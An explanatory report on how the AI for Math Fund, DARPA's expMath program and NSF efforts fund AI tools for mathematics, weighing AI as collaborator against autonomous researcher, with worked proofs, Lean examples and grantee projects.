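# Funding AI as a Collaborator for Mathematicians: The AI for Math Fund, DARPA's expMath and the Programs of 2026

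## December 2024: The AI for Math Fund and the Problem It Set Out to Solve

The AI for Math Fund gives grants to people who build artificial intelligence tools for mathematics. XTX Markets, the London trading firm of the mathematician Alex Gerko, launched it on 5 December 2024 with Renaissance Philanthropy, a Washington nonprofit that manages the fund. XTX contributed $9.2 million. Each project could receive up to $1 million for up to 24 months, according to Markets Media's *XTX Markets is Founding Donor of AI for Math Fund* (2024), a reprint of the launch release. Teams sent in 280 submissions, and XTX then increased the funding to $18 million, according to the University of Cambridge. In 2025 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, started its own program, expMath, and further money followed in 2026 as AI systems began to solve famous open problems.

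Funders have called the AI they hope to get an assistant, a copilot and a co-author. These words all describe a collaborator, which helps with parts of the research while people choose the problems and judge the results. A more ambitious aim is an autonomous researcher, which finds and proves results with little or no mathematical input from people and may even choose its own questions. A program can describe one of these aims while funding the other. The AI for Math Fund's first documents were not consistent, but they pointed mostly to the collaborator, in large part because of what the fund's tools do to a proof.

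### Proofs and proof assistants

Long proofs usually rely on lemmas, smaller statements that the author proves on the way to a larger theorem. A standard school example is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The proof uses one lemma, which is that if n² is even, then n is even.

To prove the lemma, suppose n is odd. Then n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also odd. So if n² is even, n must be even.

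Suppose that √2 = p/q, with the fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even, and by the lemma p is even. We can therefore write p = 2m for some integer m. Then 4m² = 2q², so q² = 2m², and by the lemma q is even too. But then 2 divides both p and q, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms, so no such fraction exists.

To mathematicians, decomposition means splitting a theorem into lemmas that together prove it. This is easy here, but in research, finding the right lemmas can be most of the work.

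A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a proof in its own formal language. The one that matters most here is Lean; Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq) are older. In Lean a user could state the lemma like this:

`theorem even_of_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n`

This introduces a whole number n and a hypothesis h that n² is even. The conclusion comes after the last colon. The user then has to supply a proof, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language is called formalization, or autoformalization when AI does it.

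Formalizing by hand is slow because a written proof leaves so much to the reader. The argument above assumes that q is not zero, that every fraction has a lowest-terms form, and that √2, a real number, can be compared with a ratio of whole numbers. A reader fills these gaps without noticing. In Lean, somebody has to prove each one or find a theorem that covers it in Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics already written and checked in Lean. Mathlib contains a proof that √2 is irrational, so a Lean user can cite it in one line. But it often lacks even the definitions needed for research mathematics.

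Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, wrote in Asterisk's *Automating Math* that formalization adds greatly to the mathematician's time and the length of the proof. *Special Projects*, from IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, calls the work extremely tedious and says that it takes significant expertise. A 2026 talk at the Topos Institute gave the example of a 2023 proof by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao, which volunteers formalized in Lean. In the slides, the speaker praised the effort as an advance in collaboration but called the cost of doing the same for the rest of the literature "prohibitive".

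People put up with the effort because formalization finds mistakes. *Proof Positive*, an April 2025 essay by Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, describes how researchers at Imperial College London were formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when one of them found an error in a 1965 argument by Norbert Roby that the proof relied on. A missing symbol had made Roby's argument invalid.

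Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as typed. If a translator, human or AI, wrote the lemma above with "n² is even" as both hypothesis and conclusion, Lean would accept a one-line proof of something useless. For this reason, the Topos speaker's first challenge for large-scale autoformalization was determining whether the formal version is still the same mathematics.

### What AI could do in late 2024

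In 2024 AI could solve very hard competition problems but was of little use on the hard part of research. That July, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, had helped it reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. As Asterisk describes the method, DeepMind had too little Lean text to train on, so its researchers used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, using Lean to check which attempts worked. When it could not solve a problem, it generated easier variants and practiced on those first.

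On 3 December 2024, two days before the fund's launch, Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, described where AI tools had fallen short, at an event transcribed in OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025). Tao was running a project to settle about 20 million small mathematical questions, and had expected it to be ideal for AI. Traditional brute-force computation handled perhaps 99% of them. The AI tools that people tried recovered much of that easy portion but contributed almost nothing to the rest. Tao attributed this to a shortage of data. A mathematician studying a new object may have only five or six facts about it and a vague analogy, and must guess from those what to do next.

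Tao thought AI would need "quite a few more breakthroughs" before it could solve research problems autonomously. Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, hoped to prove him wrong, and Tao said he would love that. The fund's organizers wrote their call when AI was at this stage.

### The call for proposals

The call had four categories. The first was production-grade software tools. *AI, Math, Open Source Funding Opportunity*, a copy of the call sent to a mailing list, gives as examples autoformalization tools, tools that turn formal proofs into readable prose ("auto-informalization"), and models that suggest steps to someone working on a formal proof. The next two were open-source datasets of theorems, proofs and problems, and "field building", which meant textbooks, courses and other resources for a small community. The last, "breakthrough ideas", was for high-risk approaches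 to AI-driven research.

Academics, companies and independent teams could apply if they published everything as open source and kept the project separate from any company's ordinary business. *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024) listed seven advisers: Tao; Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing at Caltech; Albert Q. Jiang, then at the French AI company Mistral; Jia Deng; Simon Frieder; Mike Frumkin; and Sean Welleck. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, five weeks after the launch.

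According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call*, a notice to the university's own researchers, the philanthropic fund was for work that neither traditional funding agencies nor industry supported adequately. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, the later page on the winners, attributes the gap to incentives: such projects would benefit mathematics as a whole, but no single university group or company has enough reason to take them on.

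The claim is plausible, and Lean's users gave independent support for it within a day of the launch. In *AI for Math fund*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Morrison (2024) listed twelve missing pieces of basic infrastructure. They included a standard way to connect Lean to language models, a replacement for an outdated program through which other software runs Lean, and general tools for premise selection, which means finding the few theorems in a huge library that are likely to help with a given proof. Jason Rute, another participant, described what a usable premise selector would involve. It has to be fast, use few resources, and keep working as the library constantly changes. Somebody must also decide whether it runs on the user's machine or on a server, and consider how that affects privacy. Rute worried that the builders of existing tools, himself included, had thought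 very little about their users.

Shreyas Srinivas's explanation, in the same thread, was that academic hiring committees do not value such work. A researcher can get a paper out of a prototype but gains little from the two years of maintenance that would make it useful. Tao had made a related point at the OpenAI event, saying that universities generally have not done this kind of infrastructure work and that government might have to lead. The fund took on some of that role using only private donations, as Tao noted when he joined its advisory board.

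Srinivas also asked who would maintain the tools, and who would pay for it, once a grant ran out. Leni Aniva, the main developer of a Lean tool called Pantograph, replied that other researchers in a Stanford lab could take over its upkeep. That answer covered one tool, and the call, which limited grants to 24 months, had no general one. This looks like its weakest point, because if the problem is that nobody has an incentive to do the work, the problem returns when the grant ends.

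### Five questions about the AI's role

Tao told the OpenAI audience that mathematics had never had a division of labor. A film has a producer, an editor and actors, while one mathematician, or a handful, comes up with the question, finds the tools, does the computations, checks the argument and writes it up. With AI and proof assistants people can start to hand these jobs out separately. What role a program gives the AI then depends on who gets which job, and five questions cover most of it:

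1. Who chooses the problem?
2. Who finds the idea of the proof?
3. Who checks the proof?
4. Who must understand it?
5. Who gets the credit?

An AI collaborator may supply some of the ideas, and software may do the checking, but people choose the problem and have to understand enough of the result to judge it. An autonomous AI researcher finds the idea itself, and people don't have to understand the result.

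The 2024 call left the choice of problem to people, and none of its example tools would generate its own questions. The "breakthrough ideas" category was broad enough to include a project that did, but applicants did not have to propose one.

It is less clear whether the mathematician or the software was meant to supply the idea of the proof. A tool that suggests the next step leaves the plan to the mathematician. But the release also listed "proof generation" among the software the fund wanted, and Tao, in *AI for Math fund*, a blog post on launch day, described the program as having "a focus on automated theorem proving". An automated theorem prover takes a statement and produces the whole proof. To prove that √2 is irrational, it has to come up with the lemma about even squares by itself. The call did not distinguish between proving a small step in somebody's larger argument, which is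 ordinary help, and proving a famous conjecture, which would be most of the research.

The proof assistant does the checking. In *AI for Math Fund*, an announcement to Coq users, the organizers described projects that combine AI and proof assistants as "especially welcome". People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

The request for auto-informalization tools makes sense only if people will read the proofs, but grantees did not have to produce proofs that people could follow. Tao was relaxed about this at the OpenAI event. He said mathematicians already rely on enormous proofs that no one person understands, and that each of them understands a part and trusts other people or computers for the rest.

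The launch release does not mention credit for work done with AI. Tao expected trouble over whether an AI that makes half the contributions to a project should be listed as a co-author or thanked in the acknowledgments. He said that mathematicians had no norms for this yet and would work them out through test cases and controversies.

The statements at the launch mostly fit the idea of AI as a collaborator. Gerko said that XTX wanted "to give mathematicians the tools they need to advance the field". Tao said that the next generation of tools could "enhance collaboration among mathematicians". In that sentence the collaborators are all human, and AI lets more of them work together. He had made a similar point two days earlier, when he said that twenty or thirty people can contribute to a formal project because Lean checks everybody's part, while the practical limit on an ordinary paper is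 five or six.

Kalil went further in an interview the day before the launch. Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024) reported that he gave the ultimate goal as a digital assistant or copilot like the ones programmers have, and added that it could help researchers, "or the AI itself", make new discoveries. The April 2025 essay has the same two aims, with AI that can "assist with and produce completely novel proofs". On the fund's page for applicants, the organizers described tools that would "automatically generate and verify mathematically rigorous claims in general", leading to a vast expansion of mathematical knowledge, but that sentence gives mathematicians no obvious role.

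These two ambitions differed less in practice than in wording, because the same tools serve both. An autoformalizer lets a mathematician check a new lemma before building on it. DeepMind had used one to make training material for AlphaProof, a system that works without a mathematician's help. A 2025 MIT News article on two of the fund's grantees lists the small amount of formalized mathematics among the main obstacles to automating discovery. A bigger open dataset would reduce that obstacle for both university groups and AI companies, and the open-source rule ensured that both could use whatever the grants produced.

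## 2025 to Mid-2026: DARPA's Plan for an AI Co-Author

Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) is a three-year program in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays 13 university teams to build and test AI for pure mathematics. Whereas the AI for Math Fund had asked applicants for whatever tools the field lacked, DARPA started from a theory of why mathematics progresses slowly, asked for an AI "co-author" to speed it up, and set numerical targets.

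### Why DARPA thought mathematics was slow

*Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), DARPA's solicitation for the program, sets out the theory. Mathematicians decompose problems by hand, using knowledge and experience to try candidate lemmas. They then have to prove the lemmas, which is slow and often goes wrong. DARPA's example is Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had a gap that took more than a year to repair. Lean could in principle help, but DARPA called translation between ordinary mathematics and Lean "exceedingly difficult".

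In a footnote, DARPA defined "lemma" broadly to include definitions and propositions. It wanted lemmas general enough to use in other problems, and it called the work of finding them abstraction. It hypothesized that automating abstraction would speed up mathematics "by orders of magnitude".

Some arithmetic shows how strong that claim is. Suppose finding and proving lemmas takes up a fraction f of a mathematician's research time, and a machine makes that part 100 times faster, which is the target DARPA set. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

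1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

If lemmas take half the time, the overall speedup is about 2. If they take 80%, it is about 4.8. Even a tenfold speedup requires lemmas to take up 91% of the time. The rest of the time goes to choosing the question, reading, and working out what the answer means. DARPA could reply that a general lemma, once found, saves work for everyone who needs it later. The gain could then exceed what the formula gives, but only if the machine's lemmas are good enough for other people to want them.

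Patrick Shafto, the program manager, openly doubted that the technology was ready. Slashdot's *Could a 'Math Genius' AI Co-author Proofs Within Three Years?*, a summary of an April 2025 report in The Register, quotes one of his slides telling prospective applicants that OpenAI's o1 model "continues to abjectly fail at basic math". In a video introducing the program, he said it was "very unclear that current AI systems can succeed at this task".

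### The missing-lemma test

DARPA divided the work into two "technical areas". Teams in the first build the AI systems, and teams in the second evaluate them every six months over 36 months. No organization could be selected for both, so no organization evaluates its own system.

DARPA sketched a test for the evaluators to develop, in which they would delete a lemma from a research paper and give the rest to the system. The system would have to propose the missing lemma or an equivalent one, formalize it, prove it, and restate the proof in ordinary English.

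With the lemma that n is even whenever n² is even deleted, the proof that √2 is irrational jumps from "p² is even" to "p is even", and the system has to work out which general fact justifies the jump. "If n is odd, then n² is odd" is logically equivalent to the lemma and should pass. "If a prime number divides n², it divides n" is harder to score because it is stronger than the original and more useful, since it also handles √3 and √5. A system might also avoid the lemma by counting factors of 2 in the equation p² = 2q². The left side has an even number of them and the right side an odd number, which is impossible. This proof is valid but doesn't recover the deleted lemma. DARPA encouraged the evaluation teams to elaborate on its sketch, and they will need a rule for cases like these.

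They also need lemmas from outside the AI's training data, so DARPA required a plan for including them. Language models train on a great deal of published mathematics, and a model trained on the paper can fill the gap from memory. Its score would then measure recall and be a poor guide to how it would do on an unsolved problem.

Using only new papers helps, but new papers repeat old lemmas. *LemmaBench* (2026) is a benchmark built from papers on the preprint server arXiv. From February 2026 it discarded every lemma that carried a reference, because the reference meant that the result was already known. A lemma taken out of its paper also often lacks assumptions stated pages earlier, so *LemmaBench* used a language model to find those assumptions and add them to the lemma.

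DARPA wanted broad coverage but named three fields in particular, each with a famous problem attached:

- partial differential equations, with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions;
- number theory, with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that governs how the prime numbers are distributed;
- computational complexity, with P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

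The systems did not have to solve these problems, though AI solved the first two in autumn 2026. The evaluation material was to range from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers.

The target is to predict and prove the lemmas correctly in 90% of evaluation problems, 100 times faster than a graduate student reproducing the solutions by hand. At that rate, 50 hours of a student's work would take 30 minutes. The speedup would be smaller for an expert in the field, who is most likely to want a co-author and might need only an afternoon for the same lemma.

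### A co-author tested alone

Both targets measure the AI's performance on its own. Prospective applicants asked about this early, and DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) includes their questions. One asked how important it was to design tools for use with a human in the loop, and DARPA answered that the evaluations "will focus on fully automated systems". Another asked whether applicants could study how mathematicians and AI systems work together. DARPA replied, "We are not studying collaborative dynamics," and wanted human subjects only to confirm that the AI was faster than they were.

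So the mathematician competes with the AI co-author in the test. This will probably affect what the teams build, because a team aiming for the 90% target has good reason to work on full automation and little reason to build a system that uses hints well or asks questions when it needs to. *Can AI quicken the pace of math discovery?* (2025), a newspaper report in The Star, described the aim as research with an AI "co-author" and, in the next sentence, as turning AI into "a superlative mathematician", a description that fits the test better.

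DARPA has a reasonable defense. Its solicitation also requires the systems to help mathematicians with "ideation around candidate proof strategies", and to do so in natural language. A good co-author needs to be able to propose a missing lemma and explain its proof in English, and a system that can do both has much of what the role requires. Joint productivity is also very hard to measure. A mathematician who has solved a problem with the tool can't then solve it afresh without it, mathematicians differ enormously in skill, and an open problem can take years. Testing a system on a deleted lemma is easier because the answer is known and the work takes hours.

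*AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on an AI system for working mathematicians, argues that such systems should be "human-in-the-loop by default" and that researchers should measure progress accordingly. The team knew of no benchmark that tested this wider range of skills in professional research.

The defense is weaker on which work to automate. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026), a paper that DARPA funded through expMath, cites a survey of students and researchers about formalization. In it, 81.7% preferred full or partial human control, and 66.7% wanted to keep control of high-level strategy while handing over the mechanical parts. Decomposition is a large part of that strategy, so DARPA's test requires the machine to do work that most of the respondents would rather keep.

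### The thirteen teams

DARPA now dates the kickoff meeting in Arlington, Virginia, to March 2026. An earlier version of its program page gave March 2025, which cannot be right because proposals were not due until 15 July 2025, and DARPA had told applicants to budget for a start on 1 January 2026. More than 130 people attended the meeting, and the page has talks from five companies: Harmonic, Axiom, Principia Labs, Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence.

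Eleven teams are building systems. Their lead institutions are Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, MIT, New York University, Princeton, Stanford, UC Berkeley, UCLA and the University of Maryland. Cornell and UC Irvine lead the evaluation.

UCLA's contract is worth up to $5,046,736 over three years, according to HigherGov's procurement record, *HR001126CE054*. The computer scientist Wei Wang leads the project, called ALPHA, which will try to decompose theorems, identify lemmas and generate new proof strategies. In UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026), Wang described the goal as expanding "how mathematicians explore and validate new ideas". Terence Tao, who also advises the AI for Math Fund, is on the team. His hopes, in a statement published by UCLA, are more modest than an AI co-author and perhaps more realistic. He looked forward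 to having software break up and formalize proofs in bulk, which he thought might open up new uses for the existing mathematical literature.

The NYU team, led by Claudio Silva and Chinmay Hegde, is building a pipeline between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians write their papers. Experts can take from a day to several weeks to formalize one page by hand, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. Silva described assistants that "can work alongside mathematicians", and the team wants them to learn how individual mathematicians write and reason. Hegde said that eighteen months earlier, the idea of AI working at the level of research mathematics "would have seemed like science fiction".

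Researchers at Maryland, who are working with MIT on a $2.6 million project called GENIUS, have both ambitions. The team plans to record how experts break problems down, including their failed attempts, and to train AI on the result. Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI* describes the product as AI "co-authors". But Arshia Soltani, a doctoral student on the project, found the end goal exciting because computers might advance theoretical computer science "entirely on their own".

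The UC Irvine team departs furthest from DARPA's original plan. In May 2026, it and colleagues at the University of Southern California received $2.6 million to study how expert mathematicians use AI tools on unsolved problems, according to UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI*. Jesse Wolfson, who leads the project, wants to know "whether it helps a working mathematician make progress", as quoted by FirstIgnite, a site that summarizes research news. This is very close to the study of collaboration that DARPA had ruled out a year before. The study cannot produce a 90% score, so it will have to supplement the missing-lemma test, but one of the two evaluation teams is now studying mathematicians and AI working together.

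These three awards alone come to about $10.2 million, more than half of what XTX Markets put into the whole AI for Math Fund.

### First papers, and no scores yet

The first evaluation was due six months after the kickoff, around September 2026. DARPA had no results on its program page in late November, so there is no public evidence yet of how close any team is to the 90% target. The page now described the goal as an "SI co-author" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), whereas UCLA had still called it an "AI co-author" in April.

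The most informative of the teams' published papers is NYU's. It describes Lea, an open-source system that lets a mathematician watch an AI agent write Lean code and step in while it runs, by editing the proof, changing the plan or refusing an action. Patel and colleagues tried it on a classical identity about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers when order doesn't matter. There are five partitions of 4: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1.

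The idea of the proof is to sort partitions by their Durfee square. This is the largest s for which the partition has at least s parts of size at least s. Adding up the partitions for each s gives

Σ p(n)Xⁿ = Σ X^(s²) / [(1 − X)(1 − X²)⋯(1 − X^s)]²

where p(n) is the number of partitions of n, and the sums run over n and s from zero. For n = 4, the term with s = 1 contributes four partitions and the term with s = 2 contributes one, the partition 2+2. That makes five, as it should.

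A mathematician outlined this argument in a few chat messages. Lea, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, turned it into a complete Lean proof, although Mathlib had no definition of a Durfee square. The mathematician sent 28 messages, most of which approved a definition or approach that the agent had proposed. The only real correction was needed near the end, when part of the system proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the statement it was supposed to prove.

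This is one case study of a known result, with no comparison against other tools, but it gives a fair picture of AI as a collaborator. The human came up with the idea of the proof and caught a mistake in the statement the machine had proved, a kind of mistake that Lean alone does not catch. The team built that role into the companion tool for papers, which marks a result "audited" only after a mathematician has reviewed it. Lea also records whether the person or the agent made each change to the code. Such logs could help with the measurement problem that DARPA avoided.

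Eduardo Teixeira, a mathematician at Oklahoma State University and a member of the NYU team, has also used AI in ordinary research. For *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), he and his co-authors used the Lea prover to check several proofs and compare formulations, then verified its output themselves. *Hardy–Littlewood Constants Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports the use of ChatGPT to "stress-test ideas", but says that its authors conceived the research program, formulated its central ideas and "retain intellectual authorship". These two papers suggest that mathematicians in DARPA's program do not yet treat AI as a co-author.

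Companies have moved faster than the program on formalization. Math Inc.'s agent Gauss completed a Lean version of the sphere-packing work for which Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) described the result in April, a month after the kickoff. By November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, had run a headline stating that AI's ability to autoformalize proofs "is changing math". DARPA had chosen a real bottleneck, but it began to ease before the program had spent most of its money.

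### Is mathematics slow, and should the military speed it up?

Shafto complains that mathematics is still done as it was centuries ago, "by people standing at chalkboards" (quoted in Mind Curiosities' *What's next for AI and math*). That may not be a problem if the hardest parts of the subject remain human, which was the rough consensus at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 with three Fields medalists present. The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026) lists these parts as defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works, and deciding which questions matter. If mathematicians spend their time on these, a machine that produces lemmas 100 times faster mostly gives them more to read. DARPA partly concedes this in its solicitation, where it attributes progress in mathematics to improved understanding and not "mere technical correctness".

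Much of the slowness, though, has nothing to do with understanding. Nobody gains much insight from spending two weeks translating a page into Lean, and mathematicians could use the time saved for thinking. Robin Rowe, a former DARPA research scientist, told The Register in 2025 that the problem would not take three years to solve. His prediction was much closer than that of the many Slashdot commenters who thought AI would never find a nontrivial proof. The proofs of 2026 show that mathematics could go faster, but not whether people will understand it any faster, which DARPA's speed target does not measure.

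The other objection is to the sponsor. DARPA is part of the US military, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers consider expMath to use artificial intelligence (AI) for fundamentally reshaping mathematics* (2025) introduced the program as a way to accelerate military technology. In the solicitation, DARPA wrote that mathematics "arguably won World War II" and that the country may not have decades to solve the hard problems it now faces. Its list of problems includes climate models, food security, quantum computing and faster ways to factor semiprimes (products of two primes). Much of the world's encryption relies on semiprimes being hard to factor, so a mathematician may reasonably worry about who would use a fast method first.

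In DARPA's favor, it expected the work to be unclassified, anticipated no limits on publishing fundamental research, and strongly encouraged open-source licenses. When applicants asked whether uses such as software verification would count in the evaluation, DARPA said no. This openness answers part of the objection, but it also weakens the national security case for the program. Shafto told SpaceWar, a military news site, that expMath could put powerful tools "at everyone's fingertips", and also called innovation in mathematics necessary for US technological leadership. America's rivals would have those tools too, so any US advantage would have to come from having more people who know how to use them.

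Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October 2026 and called for partnerships with government agencies "guided by the mathematics community" (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). DARPA consulted mathematicians before it issued its solicitation, which cites conversations with Tao, Akshay Venkatesh and Helmut Hofer. But the agency wrote the targets, and most of the mathematicians joined afterward as contractors.

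The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, lets mathematicians set more of the direction than DARPA does. It funds the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM), which opened at Carnegie Mellon in September 2025 under Jeremy Avigad. ICARM employs "innovation engineers" to help mathematicians use the new tools, and it sets no performance target for AI. At its first workshop, according to Roberts, experts on partial differential equations spent a week with experts on Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said that writing Lean code with a specialist in such equations was something neither of them "could do alone". The NSF also gives research grants through a program called AIMing (Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning). Researchers draw on both agencies. Carnegie Mellon has an expMath team as well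 as ICARM, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra* (2026) credits both a DARPA agreement and an AIMing grant.

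## September 2025 Onward: What the AI for Math Fund Paid For

On 17 September 2025 the AI for Math Fund announced its first 29 grants, worth $18 million in total. It had received 280 applications, so about one in ten succeeded, and the average grant was roughly $620,000. Tao wrote that the fund had doubled the total from $9 million because so many submissions were strong.

The 2024 call was broad enough to allow proposals for either an AI collaborator or an autonomous AI researcher. The grants are better evidence of the fund's priorities, although they also depend on which projects people proposed.

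### What the projects are for

Renaissance Philanthropy announced 29 awards but lists only 28 titles on its winners page. The table groups those 28 by main purpose, inferred from the titles and published descriptions.

| Main purpose | Number | Projects (some titles shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets, benchmarks and formalization | 7 | A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements; Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs; Mathbench; Crowdsourcing Math Benchmarks; Document-Level Autoformalization; Constraining LLMs for Theorem Proving; LLMs for Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning |
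| Tools for people writing or learning proofs | 5 | Copilots for Isabelle; Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib; Game Over or QED?; LeanAide; LeanTutor |
| Links between software systems | 4 | BRIDGE; Bridging Proof and Computation; Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases; Leaning and Rocq'ing |
| Automated proof and discovery | 8 | A Principled Approach to Proof Search; A Structured Representation of Tactics; Bridging Complexity and Automation; GNN-SMT; Learning to do Math with Vampires and Spiders; New Categorical and Topological Foundations; Sketchpad; Towards Automated Mathematical Discovery |
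| Unclear from the title | 4 | An AI-Focused Tactic for Language Learning; DEEPER; Polymath Plus; Vellum |

Some of these choices are debatable. GNN-SMT, a Stanford project, will produce both a general theorem-proving agent and a new Lean tactic, a command that carries out a step of a proof for an ordinary user. Even if all four unclear projects were about automation, that group would have 12 of the 28. Most of the grants went to things that a mathematician would use directly or that people and machines can share.

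The money could be distributed differently, because the winners page gives no amounts. Centaur Lab (2025), the Stanford group behind GNN-SMT, reported the maximum award, $1 million. If all eight automation projects received the maximum, they would account for $8 million of the $18 million.

Lean dominates the list. Morrison (2025) counted 17 abstracts that mention it in the thread *AI for Math fund projects*. Leni Aniva, one of the winners, remarked in the same thread that Renaissance Philanthropy seemed to have changed the text of the team's proposal before publishing it, so the funder may have written parts of the project descriptions on the fund's site.

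### Connecting Lean to a billion facts

The L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB) is an online encyclopedia of number theory. MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* reports that it contains more than 10⁹ concrete statements, compared with about 10⁵ results in Lean's library, Mathlib. The counts aren't directly comparable, because a Mathlib theorem often covers infinitely many cases, while an LMFDB statement usually concerns one object, such as a particular curve. Programs searching for proofs in Lean have had no access to the LMFDB.

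David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia are using their grant to connect the two. They must start with definitions, because Lean cannot use a fact about a curve's conductor (a number that measures where the curve behaves badly) until someone defines the conductor there. The LMFDB explains its terms in short pop-up entries called knowls. According to LeanBridge's *Lean LMFDB Bridge Project*, contributors add a missing definition to Mathlib and link the knowl to it, and a script then collects the linked entries into an outline of the whole project.

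Next come the facts themselves, which enter Lean as assertions that nobody has formally proved yet. Lean's usual device for this is the word `sorry`, which a user types where the proof should go. A simplified example might be:

`theorem points_X0_15 : numberOfRationalPoints X0_15 = 8 := sorry`

Lean accepts this with a warning and tracks every later theorem that depends on it. A prover can therefore use the fact while looking for a proof, and nobody can mistake the result for a finished one. If the program looks through 10,000 curves and finds an argument that needs facts about two of them, somebody has to prove only those two facts in Lean. Roe told MIT News that the facts an agent might want to consider during a search are "exponentially larger" in number than the ones it eventually needs.

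The fact in the example comes from Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which required showing that every semistable elliptic curve is modular. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − x, and it is modular if it matches a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Semistability is a technical condition on the curve. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would have produced a semistable elliptic curve that is not modular.

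Wiles's main argument works with the number 3. It can fail if the elliptic curve has a certain kind of three-point subgroup. In that case Wiles switched to 5, which can fail only if the curve also has a similar five-point subgroup. An elliptic curve with both subgroups would correspond to a rational point (one whose coordinates are fractions or whole numbers) on another curve, X₀(15). But X₀(15) has only eight rational points, and none corresponds to a semistable elliptic curve. So either 3 or 5 works for every curve Wiles needed.

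X₀(15) has the equation

y² + xy + y = x³ + x² − 10x − 10

and it is easy to check that x = 8, y = 18 is a solution, because both sides equal 486. Showing that there is no ninth rational point is much harder. Sutherland told MIT News that computer algebra systems verify the fact about X₀(15) easily, but that a proof by hand is unrealistic and that putting it into Lean may be difficult too.

Borrowing facts from a database is risky because a single false entry could let a prover "prove" anything. Roe (2026) acknowledged in a June 2026 talk, *LMFDB*, that the database has no uniform standard of checking across its sections. Roe hopes to offer a Lean file for each page that proves some of the page's claims, and named completeness claims, which say that a list leaves nothing out, as a challenge. The missing ninth point on X₀(15) is a small example of this difficulty.

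The project is well under way but unfinished. MIT's *Bridging the LMFDB and Lean* reports that participants at a workshop in Norwich that summer worked on tactics and on certificates, which are extra data that allow Lean to confirm a database entry. A second workshop will follow in January 2027. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, has a version of the team's code from 1 November 2026.

Roe argues that the LMFDB remains useful as AI improves. Language models have become good at writing code and proofs, but they are still limited by how long a computation takes, and the database already stores the results of thousands of CPU-years. Its organization helps too. Sutherland says the decision to emphasize the conductor in databases of elliptic curves made it possible for researchers using machine learning to discover a pattern called "murmurations".

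### Research theorems, whole papers and computer algebra

Kevin Buzzard's team at Imperial College London is translating the statements of recent theorems from top journals into Lean, without the proofs. Having experts write the statements is valuable because Lean can check a proof but cannot detect a mistranslated statement. Buzzard told Felix, Imperial's student newspaper, that if a machine could use these statements to translate the proofs into Lean, it would have digitized the papers and checked them for errors.

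The plan was for four researchers to produce hundreds of statements in two years. In December 2025, Ilin asked about the list on the Lean chat server, in the thread *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements* (Ilin, 2025). Buzzard replied that it would be "a bit ridiculous" to publish just ten and that he expected to need another year or so. The team released 50 in August 2026, sooner than he had expected but far fewer than planned. *The Annals Challenge*, on Buzzard's blog Xena, put this at about 20% of the papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020.

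Getting from 20% to anywhere near 100% will be hard, because many theorems use objects that Mathlib does not have. In one of Buzzard's examples, a paper about the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, nobody can state the main result until someone has defined the Fukaya category. The team has added many definitions to Mathlib, and these may prove as useful as the dataset. "Accelerating the formalisation of mathematics is a necessary part of accelerating mathematics itself," Buzzard said, as quoted in Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*.

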